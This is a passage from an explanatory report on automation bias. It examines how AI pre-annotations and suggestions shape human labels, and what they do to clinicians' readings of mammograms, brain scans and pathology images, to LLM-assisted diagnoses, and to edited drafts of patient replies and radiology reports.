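The weaker annotator improved with either tagger. The stronger annotator gained nothing from the accurate tagger and did worse with the weak one, despite having tagged the same sentences before. Some of the new errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they concentrated more when tagging by hand, although they felt it left more room for oversights.

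The stronger annotator made different kinds of errors with suggestions, even when accuracy barely changed. Working by hand, this annotator made scattered mistakes. With the accurate tagger, four of roughly nine mistakes were past participles tagged as adjectives, an error the tagger also tended to make. An accuracy figure doesn't show this change, but a model trained on the labels can learn the repeated error, whereas scattered mistakes contain no pattern to learn.

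The evidence is thin because each comparison covers only about 500 words, so the stronger annotator's loss with the weak tagger amounts to about 12 words. Fort and Sagot also cite an experiment by Rehbein and colleagues in which six annotators labelled word meanings and poor suggestions did not corrupt their judgements overall.

Suggestions from the best tagger cut the time needed to label ten sentences to about 2.5 minutes, from 7.5 for the stronger annotator and 11.5 for the weaker one. But of eight taggers, only the worst, at 66.5% accuracy, made the work significantly slower than the others did. A tagger that got 18% of words wrong saved about as much time as one that got under 4% wrong, so a team that chooses its tagger by the time it saves could easily pick one that makes the labels worse.

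Results are more favourable for biomedical text. Fort and Sagot describe an experiment by Alex and colleagues in which curators read scientific papers and recorded which proteins interact. Perfect suggestions cut the curators' time by more than a third and helped them miss less, and imperfect suggestions still saved nearly a quarter. But a system that highlights the names of proteins or drugs leaves most of the text blank, so a reader may pass over a name that the system missed. Tagging doesn't carry this risk, because a tagger proposes something for every word. A trial of pre-annotation should therefore measure bias as well as speed, as Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013) set out to do with clinical trial announcements in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*.

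### Crowdworkers and open-ended themes

Many labels lack the detailed rules that grammar has. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. The workers ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it.

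One group worked unaided. Three others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, either as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted answers. A fifth group saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, and two more repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston. The conference abstract gives 350 annotators, which matches the design of seven groups, each with 1,000 readings to do at 20 per person. The preprint gives 410, perhaps because some workers left their batches unfinished and others took over.

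The majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented them. The researchers then scored each model against the labels that people had made with its help, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's themes that were right with the share of the right themes that it found. GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 on the unaided labels to 0.79, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79, though neither model had changed. For health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For talk of life after the pandemic, where the model and unaided people already agreed well, it stayed at 0.81.

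Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19 excerpts from the conversations in which someone had based a health decision on data, while unaided workers found only four. A health department would draw quite different conclusions about its public from the two sets of results.

Majority voting, which usually cancels out individual mistakes, strengthened the effect here because all five workers had seen the same suggestion. Suppose a suggestion raises each worker's chance of ticking a theme from 45% to 70%, and the workers decide independently. The chance that at least three of the five tick it then rises from 41% to 84%.

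The suggestions changed the labels in this experiment, but the results don't establish that they made the labels worse. The unaided workers had only low to medium agreement with one another, and someone scanning 20 boxes will miss some that apply, so some suggestions may have been useful reminders. Schroeder and colleagues had no blind judges, like those in the parser study, to say which labels were better. For a test set, the shift is a problem even if the labels improved, because the model's own output has shaped the answers used to score it.

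The suggestions did not save time either. Workers in the New York experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which accounts for some of the difference and could hide a small saving. They reported greater confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple check questions about as often as the other workers. A project that relies on annotators to say when they are unsure might therefore receive fewer reports of doubt without getting better labels.

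### Why agreement rises

A shared suggestion can raise agreement even while accuracy falls. If the earlier hypothetical graders review suggestions from a system that is wrong 20% of the time, 9.6% of their labels are wrong, compared with 8% when they work unaided. Yet two of them will agree on 87% of cases, compared with 85% when unaided, even if each decides independently after seeing the suggestion.

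The Treebank figures fit this pattern. Correcting reduced disagreement by 43% but errors by only 26%. When two annotators disagree, usually one of them is wrong, so subtracting half the disagreement rate from the error rate gives a rough estimate of how often both make the same mistake. The result is 1.8% of words for hand tagging (5.4 − 3.6) and about 2% for correcting (4.0 − 2.05). This suggests that correcting removed many individual slips but left shared mistakes about as common as before. Some of the shared mistakes may be faults in the benchmark, which would look the same in these figures.

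Review can also raise agreement when reviewers don't start from the same suggestion. In a second experiment, Berzak and colleagues had two students annotate each sentence from scratch and two others each review one of those versions. Agreement rose from 94.8% to 95.7% on parts of speech and from 88.3% to 90.3% on links and relations together. Each reviewer started from a different person's work, so a shared suggestion could not have caused the rise. This makes it much better evidence that review removed errors.

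Language models are also prone to anchoring when they review labels. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) found that showing models a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made.

### Boundaries and meanings in video

Suggestions can raise agreement between annotators by removing disagreement that is worth keeping. Suppose one annotator marks the start of a fight in a video at 10 seconds and another at 12. If a suggestion leads both to put 11, agreement rises and nothing of value is lost. Agreement also rises if one annotator sees a fight, the other sees horseplay, and a suggestion leads both to write "fight", but then the dataset loses a real difference of interpretation.

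Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to measure the two separately. They asked 18 university volunteers to divide surveillance videos into events, name each event, and mark it as normal or abnormal (criminal, accidental or catastrophic). Each person labelled five videos with suggestions and five without, for a total of 180 sessions across 30 videos. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

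To measure the boundaries, the researchers matched up the segments that different people had marked for the same event and calculated the spread of their start and end times. With suggestions, the spread fell by about a quarter for starts and by more than 40% for ends. To measure meaning, they calculated the entropy of the labels in each video:

entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of the video's running time that all annotators together gave to a label. Entropy is zero if everything has the same label and rises as the labels become more varied. It hardly changed, falling from 1.18 to 1.17 for event types and from 0.64 to 0.60 for normal or abnormal labels. Gutiérrez and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions mainly tidied up the boundaries, though they don't claim that all meaningful disagreement survived.

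The distinction is a good one, but entropy is the wrong measure for its second part. If two annotators agree that the first half of a video is normal and the second half abnormal, the entropy is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one calls the whole video normal and the other calls it all abnormal. Entropy measures how varied the labels are, whether the variety comes from the video or from the annotators, so disagreement could disappear without changing the entropy. Comparing the labels that different people gave to the same moment would measure disagreement directly.

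The finding that suggestions did not pull annotators away from the human consensus has a similar weakness. Assisted annotations matched the consensus about as well as unaided ones, at 0.64 and 0.63. But the researchers built the consensus for each video from all six of its annotations, including the assisted ones, so any pull on the annotators would have shifted the consensus too. A consensus of only unaided annotations would be a fairer test.

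The records of what people did with the suggestions are more convincing. Annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, relabelled half, and reversed the normal or abnormal mark on 32%, so these volunteers were clearly not approving whatever they saw. They never deleted a segment, which might mean that the suggestions determined which events they noticed, but merging a segment with its neighbour can have much the same effect as deleting it.

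So much relabelling suggests that the proposed labels were often poor, which may be why they had little visible effect on the meaning of the annotations. The crowdworkers in New York rated the suggestions they received as fairly helpful and adopted most of them. A better video system could save more time and more strongly influence how people interpret what they see.

### When pre-annotation is safe

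Pre-annotation is safest when written rules settle most cases, because reviewers can then check suggestions against the rules instead of relying on a first impression. Suggestions don't make up for missing rules. One of the Treebank's texts used a symbol many times for chemical and other formulas, and the rules didn't specify its part of speech. Annotators tagged it differently, and this text accounted for a disproportionate share of their disagreement when correcting suggested tags.

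Reviewers also need to be able to spot errors at the speed they work. Treebank annotators corrected sentence structure at about 750 words an hour, but they proofread already corrected text at about 4,000. At that speed, Marcus and colleagues report, they could fix gross errors but had no time to check whether they agreed with the placement of every prepositional phrase in the sentence. The workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues similarly tended to miss figures that broke the task's definitions.

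The system has to be accurate on the material being annotated, which may differ from its training data. The parsers in the experiment with learners' essays, for example, had been trained on web text. People adjust to the quality of suggestions to some extent. *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of an Alsatian dialect by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, found that annotators adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. But if a tool is excellent on most sentences, people could become less careful before they reach the few it handles poorly. The Treebank's own parser handled this well by leaving a phrase unattached whenever it could not determine the phrase's role with certainty, so annotators had to place it themselves.

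Corrected labels are unsafe for testing even under good conditions. In the experiment by Berzak and colleagues, the annotators for part-of-speech tagging were experienced and had detailed guidelines, and the taggers were already about 95% accurate. The Turbo tagger got 4.7% of words wrong when tested on labels made from scratch, but appeared to get only 2.4% wrong when tested on its own corrected output.

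## How AI suggestions change clinicians' readings

When a clinician accepts a wrong AI suggestion, the result can be a bad label and the wrong care for a patient. Research on the subject covers three easily confused questions: whether AI assistance helps clinicians on average, how much harm a wrong suggestion does, and how often suggestions are wrong in practice. A single experiment rarely answers all three, because measuring the harm requires showing clinicians many wrong suggestions, and the results then can't show how clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

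### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS. Its main categories run from 1, for nothing abnormal, to 5, for findings that strongly suggest cancer, and the category largely determines whether the patient has a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

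Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These gaps are larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions raised its score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The suggestions were also simulated, and a real system's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones the researchers chose. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as suggesting hypotheses, not demonstrating effects.

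A later experiment, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, tested a commercial AI product for mammography. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported the results in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers judged 60 cases alone and judged them again six weeks later with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

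The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times a second against 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds against 0.56). These differences look too small to explain why readers found so many fewer of these cancers with the AI. Perhaps the missing alert mainly changed how they judged what they saw, but these figures are averages over the whole image, so they can't show whether readers looked at the tumour.

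On 14 cases where the AI wrongly flagged something, the share that readers correctly cleared still rose, from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The product marks any area that scores at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion and displays the score. On one normal mammogram, it marked two areas at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall this patient when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. A low score next to a worrying spot may well reassure readers. Or readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would also lower their sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed. Their results on the cancers that the AI did flag would help to separate these explanations.

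Losses in other medical tasks seem to be smaller. Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of research on tasks such as reading ECGs and giving drugs. In that analysis, faulty advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely, which would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%.

### Experience protects, but not completely

Three further experiments compared junior and senior readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial system that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The system produced at least one false alarm on half the scans.

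In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written descriptions of breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. The trainees classed as advanced were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

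In the third experiment, reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants first answered without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its answer with a confidence percentage. After seeing the AI's answer, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

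| Experiment | What the two figures compare | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct grades with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | 79.7%, 19.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Healthy arteries rated "certainly" clear without the AI, then with its false alarm | 63%, 23% | 63%, 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct management with a sensible estimate, then with a wrong one | 77.3%, 45.3% | 90.7%, 89.3% |
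| Rainey and colleagues | Correct answers before the AI's wrong verdict, then after it | 59.0%, 49.4% | 68.6%, 64.3% |

The more experienced group lost less in every experiment. The groups were small, with only three radiologists at each level in the aneurysm experiment, and the difference in accuracy between students and radiographers could be due to chance. But the pattern held across quite different tasks.

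Part of the explanation is that experts make smaller errors themselves, so under the weighted-average model they should give advice less weight. They also seem better at telling good advice from bad. When Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked trainees to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from 1 to 5, the advanced group's median was 5 for sensible estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior group. Qualified radiographers also benefited from correct AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the AI's verdict was right, slightly more than the students' 13.0, so they were not protecting themselves by ignoring it.

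It is harder to explain why wrong suggestions hardly affected advanced trainees but made the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues much less accurate. One likely reason is that the trainees read descriptions instead of images. A report that describes a suspicious mass clearly contradicts a low risk estimate. With a mammogram, the radiologist first has to decide whether there is a mass, and the suggestion can influence that decision too.

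Junior readers can also gain the most from AI. In the aneurysm experiment, the least experienced radiologists found 69% of aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. The most experienced group had little room to improve, and went from 94% to 97%. But with the AI, the juniors also recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms they assessed, compared with 9 when they saw the same arteries without it.

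Even a sceptical expert may record what the AI suggested. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they didn't believe, because of the legal risk if it turned out to be real. A label from such a case would reflect the reader's worry about being sued as much as their opinion of the scan.

### How much weight pathologists gave the AI

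Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to assess 20 images unaided, then repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. They had only ten seconds per image for half of each round. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI's suggestions reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. They were less helpful for judging whether the percentage met the 25% minimum for a common DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert moved an estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement.

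Both results can hold because an estimate can move closer to the true value and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the true figure is 26%, an expert first estimates 45%, and the AI's estimate of 20% leads the expert to revise to 24%. The error shrinks from 19 points to 2, but the sample now wrongly fails the threshold. The researchers calculated their 7% rate of automation bias by dividing these 38 switches by all 560 assessments, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right.

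To estimate the AI's influence on the percentages themselves, the researchers fitted a linear mixed-effects model to all 560 assessments at once:

assisted estimate = constant + b₁ × own estimate + b₂ × AI estimate + personal adjustment + error

The personal adjustment accounts for people whose estimates are consistently high or low. The model can also use cases in which the expert and the AI gave the same number, where the simpler weight-of-advice formula would divide by zero. The values of b₁ and b₂ that best fit the data were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. For a given first estimate, an AI estimate 10 points higher went with a final answer 4.4 points higher.

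With the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because people's estimates change between rounds even without help. Suppose the correct answer is 50%, and an expert says 40% in the first round but would have said 50% in the second without the AI. If the AI's estimate is 52%, the model will attribute to the AI a change that would have happened anyway. The same problem affects the comparison under time pressure, since a rushed first estimate is a worse predictor of the second. A group that repeated the task without the AI would show how much of the 0.44 is due to the AI.

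Even taken at face value, a weight of 0.44 isn't excessive for advice that is usually about as good as one's own judgement. But the experts gave too much weight to the AI's worse estimates, even though they gave them less weight than the better ones.

### Advice from language models

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered to practise in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

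About 70% of participants consulted the AI recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, this implies a loss of about 28 points on the cases with them.

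Physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice from ChatGPT after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 28-point difference includes the help that the other group got from correct advice, as in the first mammography experiment.

AI advice can also improve physicians' decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest symptoms and asked four questions about the patient's care. The physicians answered, saw advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among the half whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among the half whose patient was a Black woman.

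Many of the gains came from one question. At first, only 12% of physicians correctly chose to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. The physicians had already committed to an answer, and a good suggestion led them to change it, which is the reverse of anchoring on the AI.

Still, the study covered only one patient, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI advice, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering. The result also depended on what GPT-4 happened to recommend. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. If the physicians had seen that recommendation, it would have confirmed the majority's mistake.

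Access to a good model doesn't guarantee any benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Sánchez reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. These physicians were already leaving most of the model's advantage unused, so telling them to be more sceptical of AI would have been a mistake.

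### When the patients contradicted the AI

One might expect clinicians in ordinary practice to notice a bad AI system from its results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

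In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive", so the labels did not predict who would benefit. The 105 physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

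Because the physicians followed the labels, they lacked the evidence they needed. A typical participant withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. The average rating for this group almost exactly matches the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, as though nobody would have recovered without treatment. In the other group, where physicians left about 13 patients untreated and could compare them with treated patients, their average rating was nearly right.

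More evidence didn't correct physicians' judgments in the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians withheld the drug more often, but still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer was 0. The AI's labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, but not the whole error, because people tend to believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, even without an AI.

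Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. A doctor treating a familiar illness would have more to go on. But the physicians had the advantage of learning the outcome after every decision, whereas a label reviewer who accepts a wrong label usually hears nothing more about it.

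### A net gain with a large loss inside it

The best evidence that AI helps on average comes from randomised trials with real patients. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

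Smaller studies of readers have found similar effects. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists reviewed their own earlier grades with a commercial AI's output beside them. They changed only 9.7% of the grades. Of the breasts that two experts had graded as suspicious, the trainees graded 72.0% as suspicious before the review and 82.3% after it. As in the chest-pain study, some of this increase may come from looking twice.

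These gains are compatible with the heavy losses in the Nottingham experiment. Take 1,000 cancers, and suppose the AI flags 900 of them and misses 100. Suppose too that its flags help radiologists find an extra 12 of every 100 flagged cancers. On the cancers it misses, use the measured fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%:

gain on flagged cancers = 900 × 0.12 = 108

loss on missed cancers = 100 × (0.71 − 0.39) = 32

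net gain = 108 − 32 = 76 cancers

Radiologists find 76 more cancers with the AI, although their sensitivity on the ones it misses almost halves. Whether they find more cancers overall depends on how often the AI misses one. With these figures, the gain disappears once it misses about 27% of cancers. In the Nottingham test set, the AI had flagged 26 cancers and missed 14, a miss rate of 35%. Radiologists who behaved the same way in both settings would therefore find fewer cancers with the AI in that experiment, but more in a clinic where it missed only 10%.

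Rainey and colleagues found that students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points on examinations where the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy rose from 49.9% to 54.3%, even though the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. AI accuracy this close to chance isn't typical of clinical work, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, so the size of these effects may be different in practice.

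As in the hypothetical retinopathy example, the remaining errors shift towards cases the AI gets wrong. Of the 100 cancers the AI misses, radiologists mislabel 61 with its help and 29 without it.

### How often suggestions are wrong

The experiments that measured harm do not show how often it occurs in practice, because the researchers chose the share of wrong suggestions. That share was 30% in the main set of the first mammography experiment and 50% for the physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT. Screening systems that have passed trials are wrong much less often. Sánchez reports that a system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in 900 people with diabetes.

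An AI that performs well in one setting may not do so in another. The AI that read X-rays for the radiographers had performed well in laboratory tests but got nine of 21 clinical examinations wrong. Sánchez also describes a model already in clinical use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

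A single error rate also hides the difference between alarms and all-clears. Kim and colleagues point out that when a disease is rare, even an accurate system produces more false alarms than true ones. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% reads 1,000 scans:

| | Aneurysm | No aneurysm | Share of these outputs that are wrong |
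|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 19 | 98 | 84% |
| System gives the all-clear | 1 | 882 | 0.1% |

The system is right about 90% of the time, but most of its alarms are false and nearly all of its all-clears are correct. A radiologist who works with it for a few months will learn to check the alarms carefully and trust the all-clears. Many readers in the aneurysm experiment already assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might have missed. That is reasonable on almost every scan, but when the software does miss an aneurysm, the reader is unlikely to find it.

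## How people edit written drafts

A radiologist who corrects a BI-RADS category picks another one from a short list. Many AI systems now draft text, such as a reply to a patient or a report on a scan, which a clinician edits before sending or signing it. The edited text becomes the label. The undercorrection and overcorrection rates are hard to apply to such labels because a text can contain several errors, and two quite different texts can both be right.

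In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians answer the same 40 patient messages, then estimated how much editing one clinician would save by starting from another's reply. Their score combines the share of the draft that the editor could keep with the share of the finished reply that the draft already contained. A colleague's reply saved only 24% of the edits on average, and the best AI drafts saved 25% to 26%. A clinician may therefore rewrite most of a draft that a colleague would have sent unchanged. In a large comparison of chest X-ray reports, described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted only 73.3% of the reports that radiologists had written, close to the 70.5% they accepted from an AI.

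Omissions are also harder for reviewers to notice than wrong sentences, because nothing on the page prompts them to think of what is missing. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, makes this point and cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But many speech-recognition errors are misheard words, which tend to look odd on the page, so they may be easier to catch than omissions.

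A draft also determines what the reply covers, its order and its length before the reviewer has formed a view. A reviewer who checks it sentence by sentence can approve every sentence and still send a reply they would never have written. Fluent, confident wording may make this worse. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Draft replies to patients

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered messages from fictional cancer patients and then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. Other physicians sorted the content of all three sets into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts,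 but it clearly differed from that in the doctors' own replies.

Some of the added content was probably useful, such as the extra education and advice on what to do if things got worse, which a busy doctor may leave out only for lack of time. But the drafts were less likely to include instructions to come in for an examination or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death, mostly because it was wrong about how urgent the case was. The doctors were assessing unedited drafts, so these figures don't show how many dangerous replies patients would have received.

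Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the case, though they were supposed to use the model to phrase their own. Agreement between doctors on the content of replies also rose, from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52, but a shared draft would raise agreement whether or not the replies improved.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) examined what doctors change in AI drafts. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, they wrote one answer from scratch, produced one by editing a GPT-4o draft by hand, and produced one by instructing the model to change its draft. When editing by hand, they left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged. In the other 34, they made 39 deletions and 14 additions.

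One surgeon kept a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair a week after the operation, although he would have told them to wait two weeks. He knowingly applied the "good enough" threshold, leaving the advice unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

The threshold seems to depend partly on effort. When the surgeons could type an instruction instead of editing the text themselves, they changed 51 drafts rather than 34 and rated the work as less demanding. Using instructions wasn't quicker, though. Each changed draft took 85 seconds on average, partly because it needed two or three instructions.

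Even with so little editing, the drafts led to better answers. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was produced, rated both kinds of assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated unaided answers as harmful 14 times, drafts edited by hand seven times and drafts changed by instruction five times. These ratings may be a little generous, since a surgeon who lets "one week" stand while editing may also let it pass while rating. But many of the unaided answers were very short, and one reply about taking blood-pressure tablets on the day of surgery told the patient only to follow the doctor's instructions.

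The time saved came from the drafts that the surgeon left unchanged. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average and handling a draft took 28, but drafts that the surgeon edited by hand took 50. The unchanged drafts must therefore have averaged about 21 seconds each. They were roughly 60 words long, so this was enough time to read them once and not much more.

Doctors edit more in everyday practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they sent. A real message may depend on details such as last week's blood test, unlike a general question about cataract surgery, which has a standard answer.

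At a hospital described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft kept about 86% of its words. The 86% figure excludes everyone who deleted nearly everything, but it suggests that people who use a draft seldom rework it heavily. Similarly, the cataract surgeons said they usually deleted a draft and started again when they strongly disagreed with it. The hospital's clinicians wrote faster with a draft but took longer to read before acting, and they spent about as much time on messages overall as they did without one.

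These drafts came from models that are now old, and drafts from better models need less editing. In Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues' *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, they gave an average of 2.38 to drafts from the tool built into the hospital's record software, and about 1.4 to drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They estimated the effort without editing the drafts. If the estimates hold up, clinicians will leave more drafts unchanged, and the remaining faults will be harder to spot.

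Translators have worked this way for much longer. In post-editing, a program translates a text and a translator corrects the result. The finished translation tends to keep traces of the machine's version, such as plainer vocabulary and sentence structure closer to the original language, a style researchers call "post-editese". A translator can find a sentence the program skipped by comparing the translation with the original, but a doctor who edits a reply has no original that lists everything the reply should contain.

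### Draft radiology reports

Even without AI, radiologists rarely write a report from scratch. They often load a template that describes a normal scan, then change the lines where they see something abnormal. Trials of AI drafts therefore often compare them with templates, and a radiologist who overlooks a tumour can leave a false "normal" in the report with either one.

In Acosta, Dogra and colleagues' *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting some reports from the normal template and others from a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. The median time per report was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.38 significant errors per report with the template (11 errors in 29 reports) and 0.27 with the drafts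 (about eight in 30). These counts are too small to rule out a harmful effect of the planted errors. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

A much larger study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), followed radiologists in an Illinois hospital network who used AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays of real patients. Their average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, while radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no change. Those who used the drafts edited them a good deal, making a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays.

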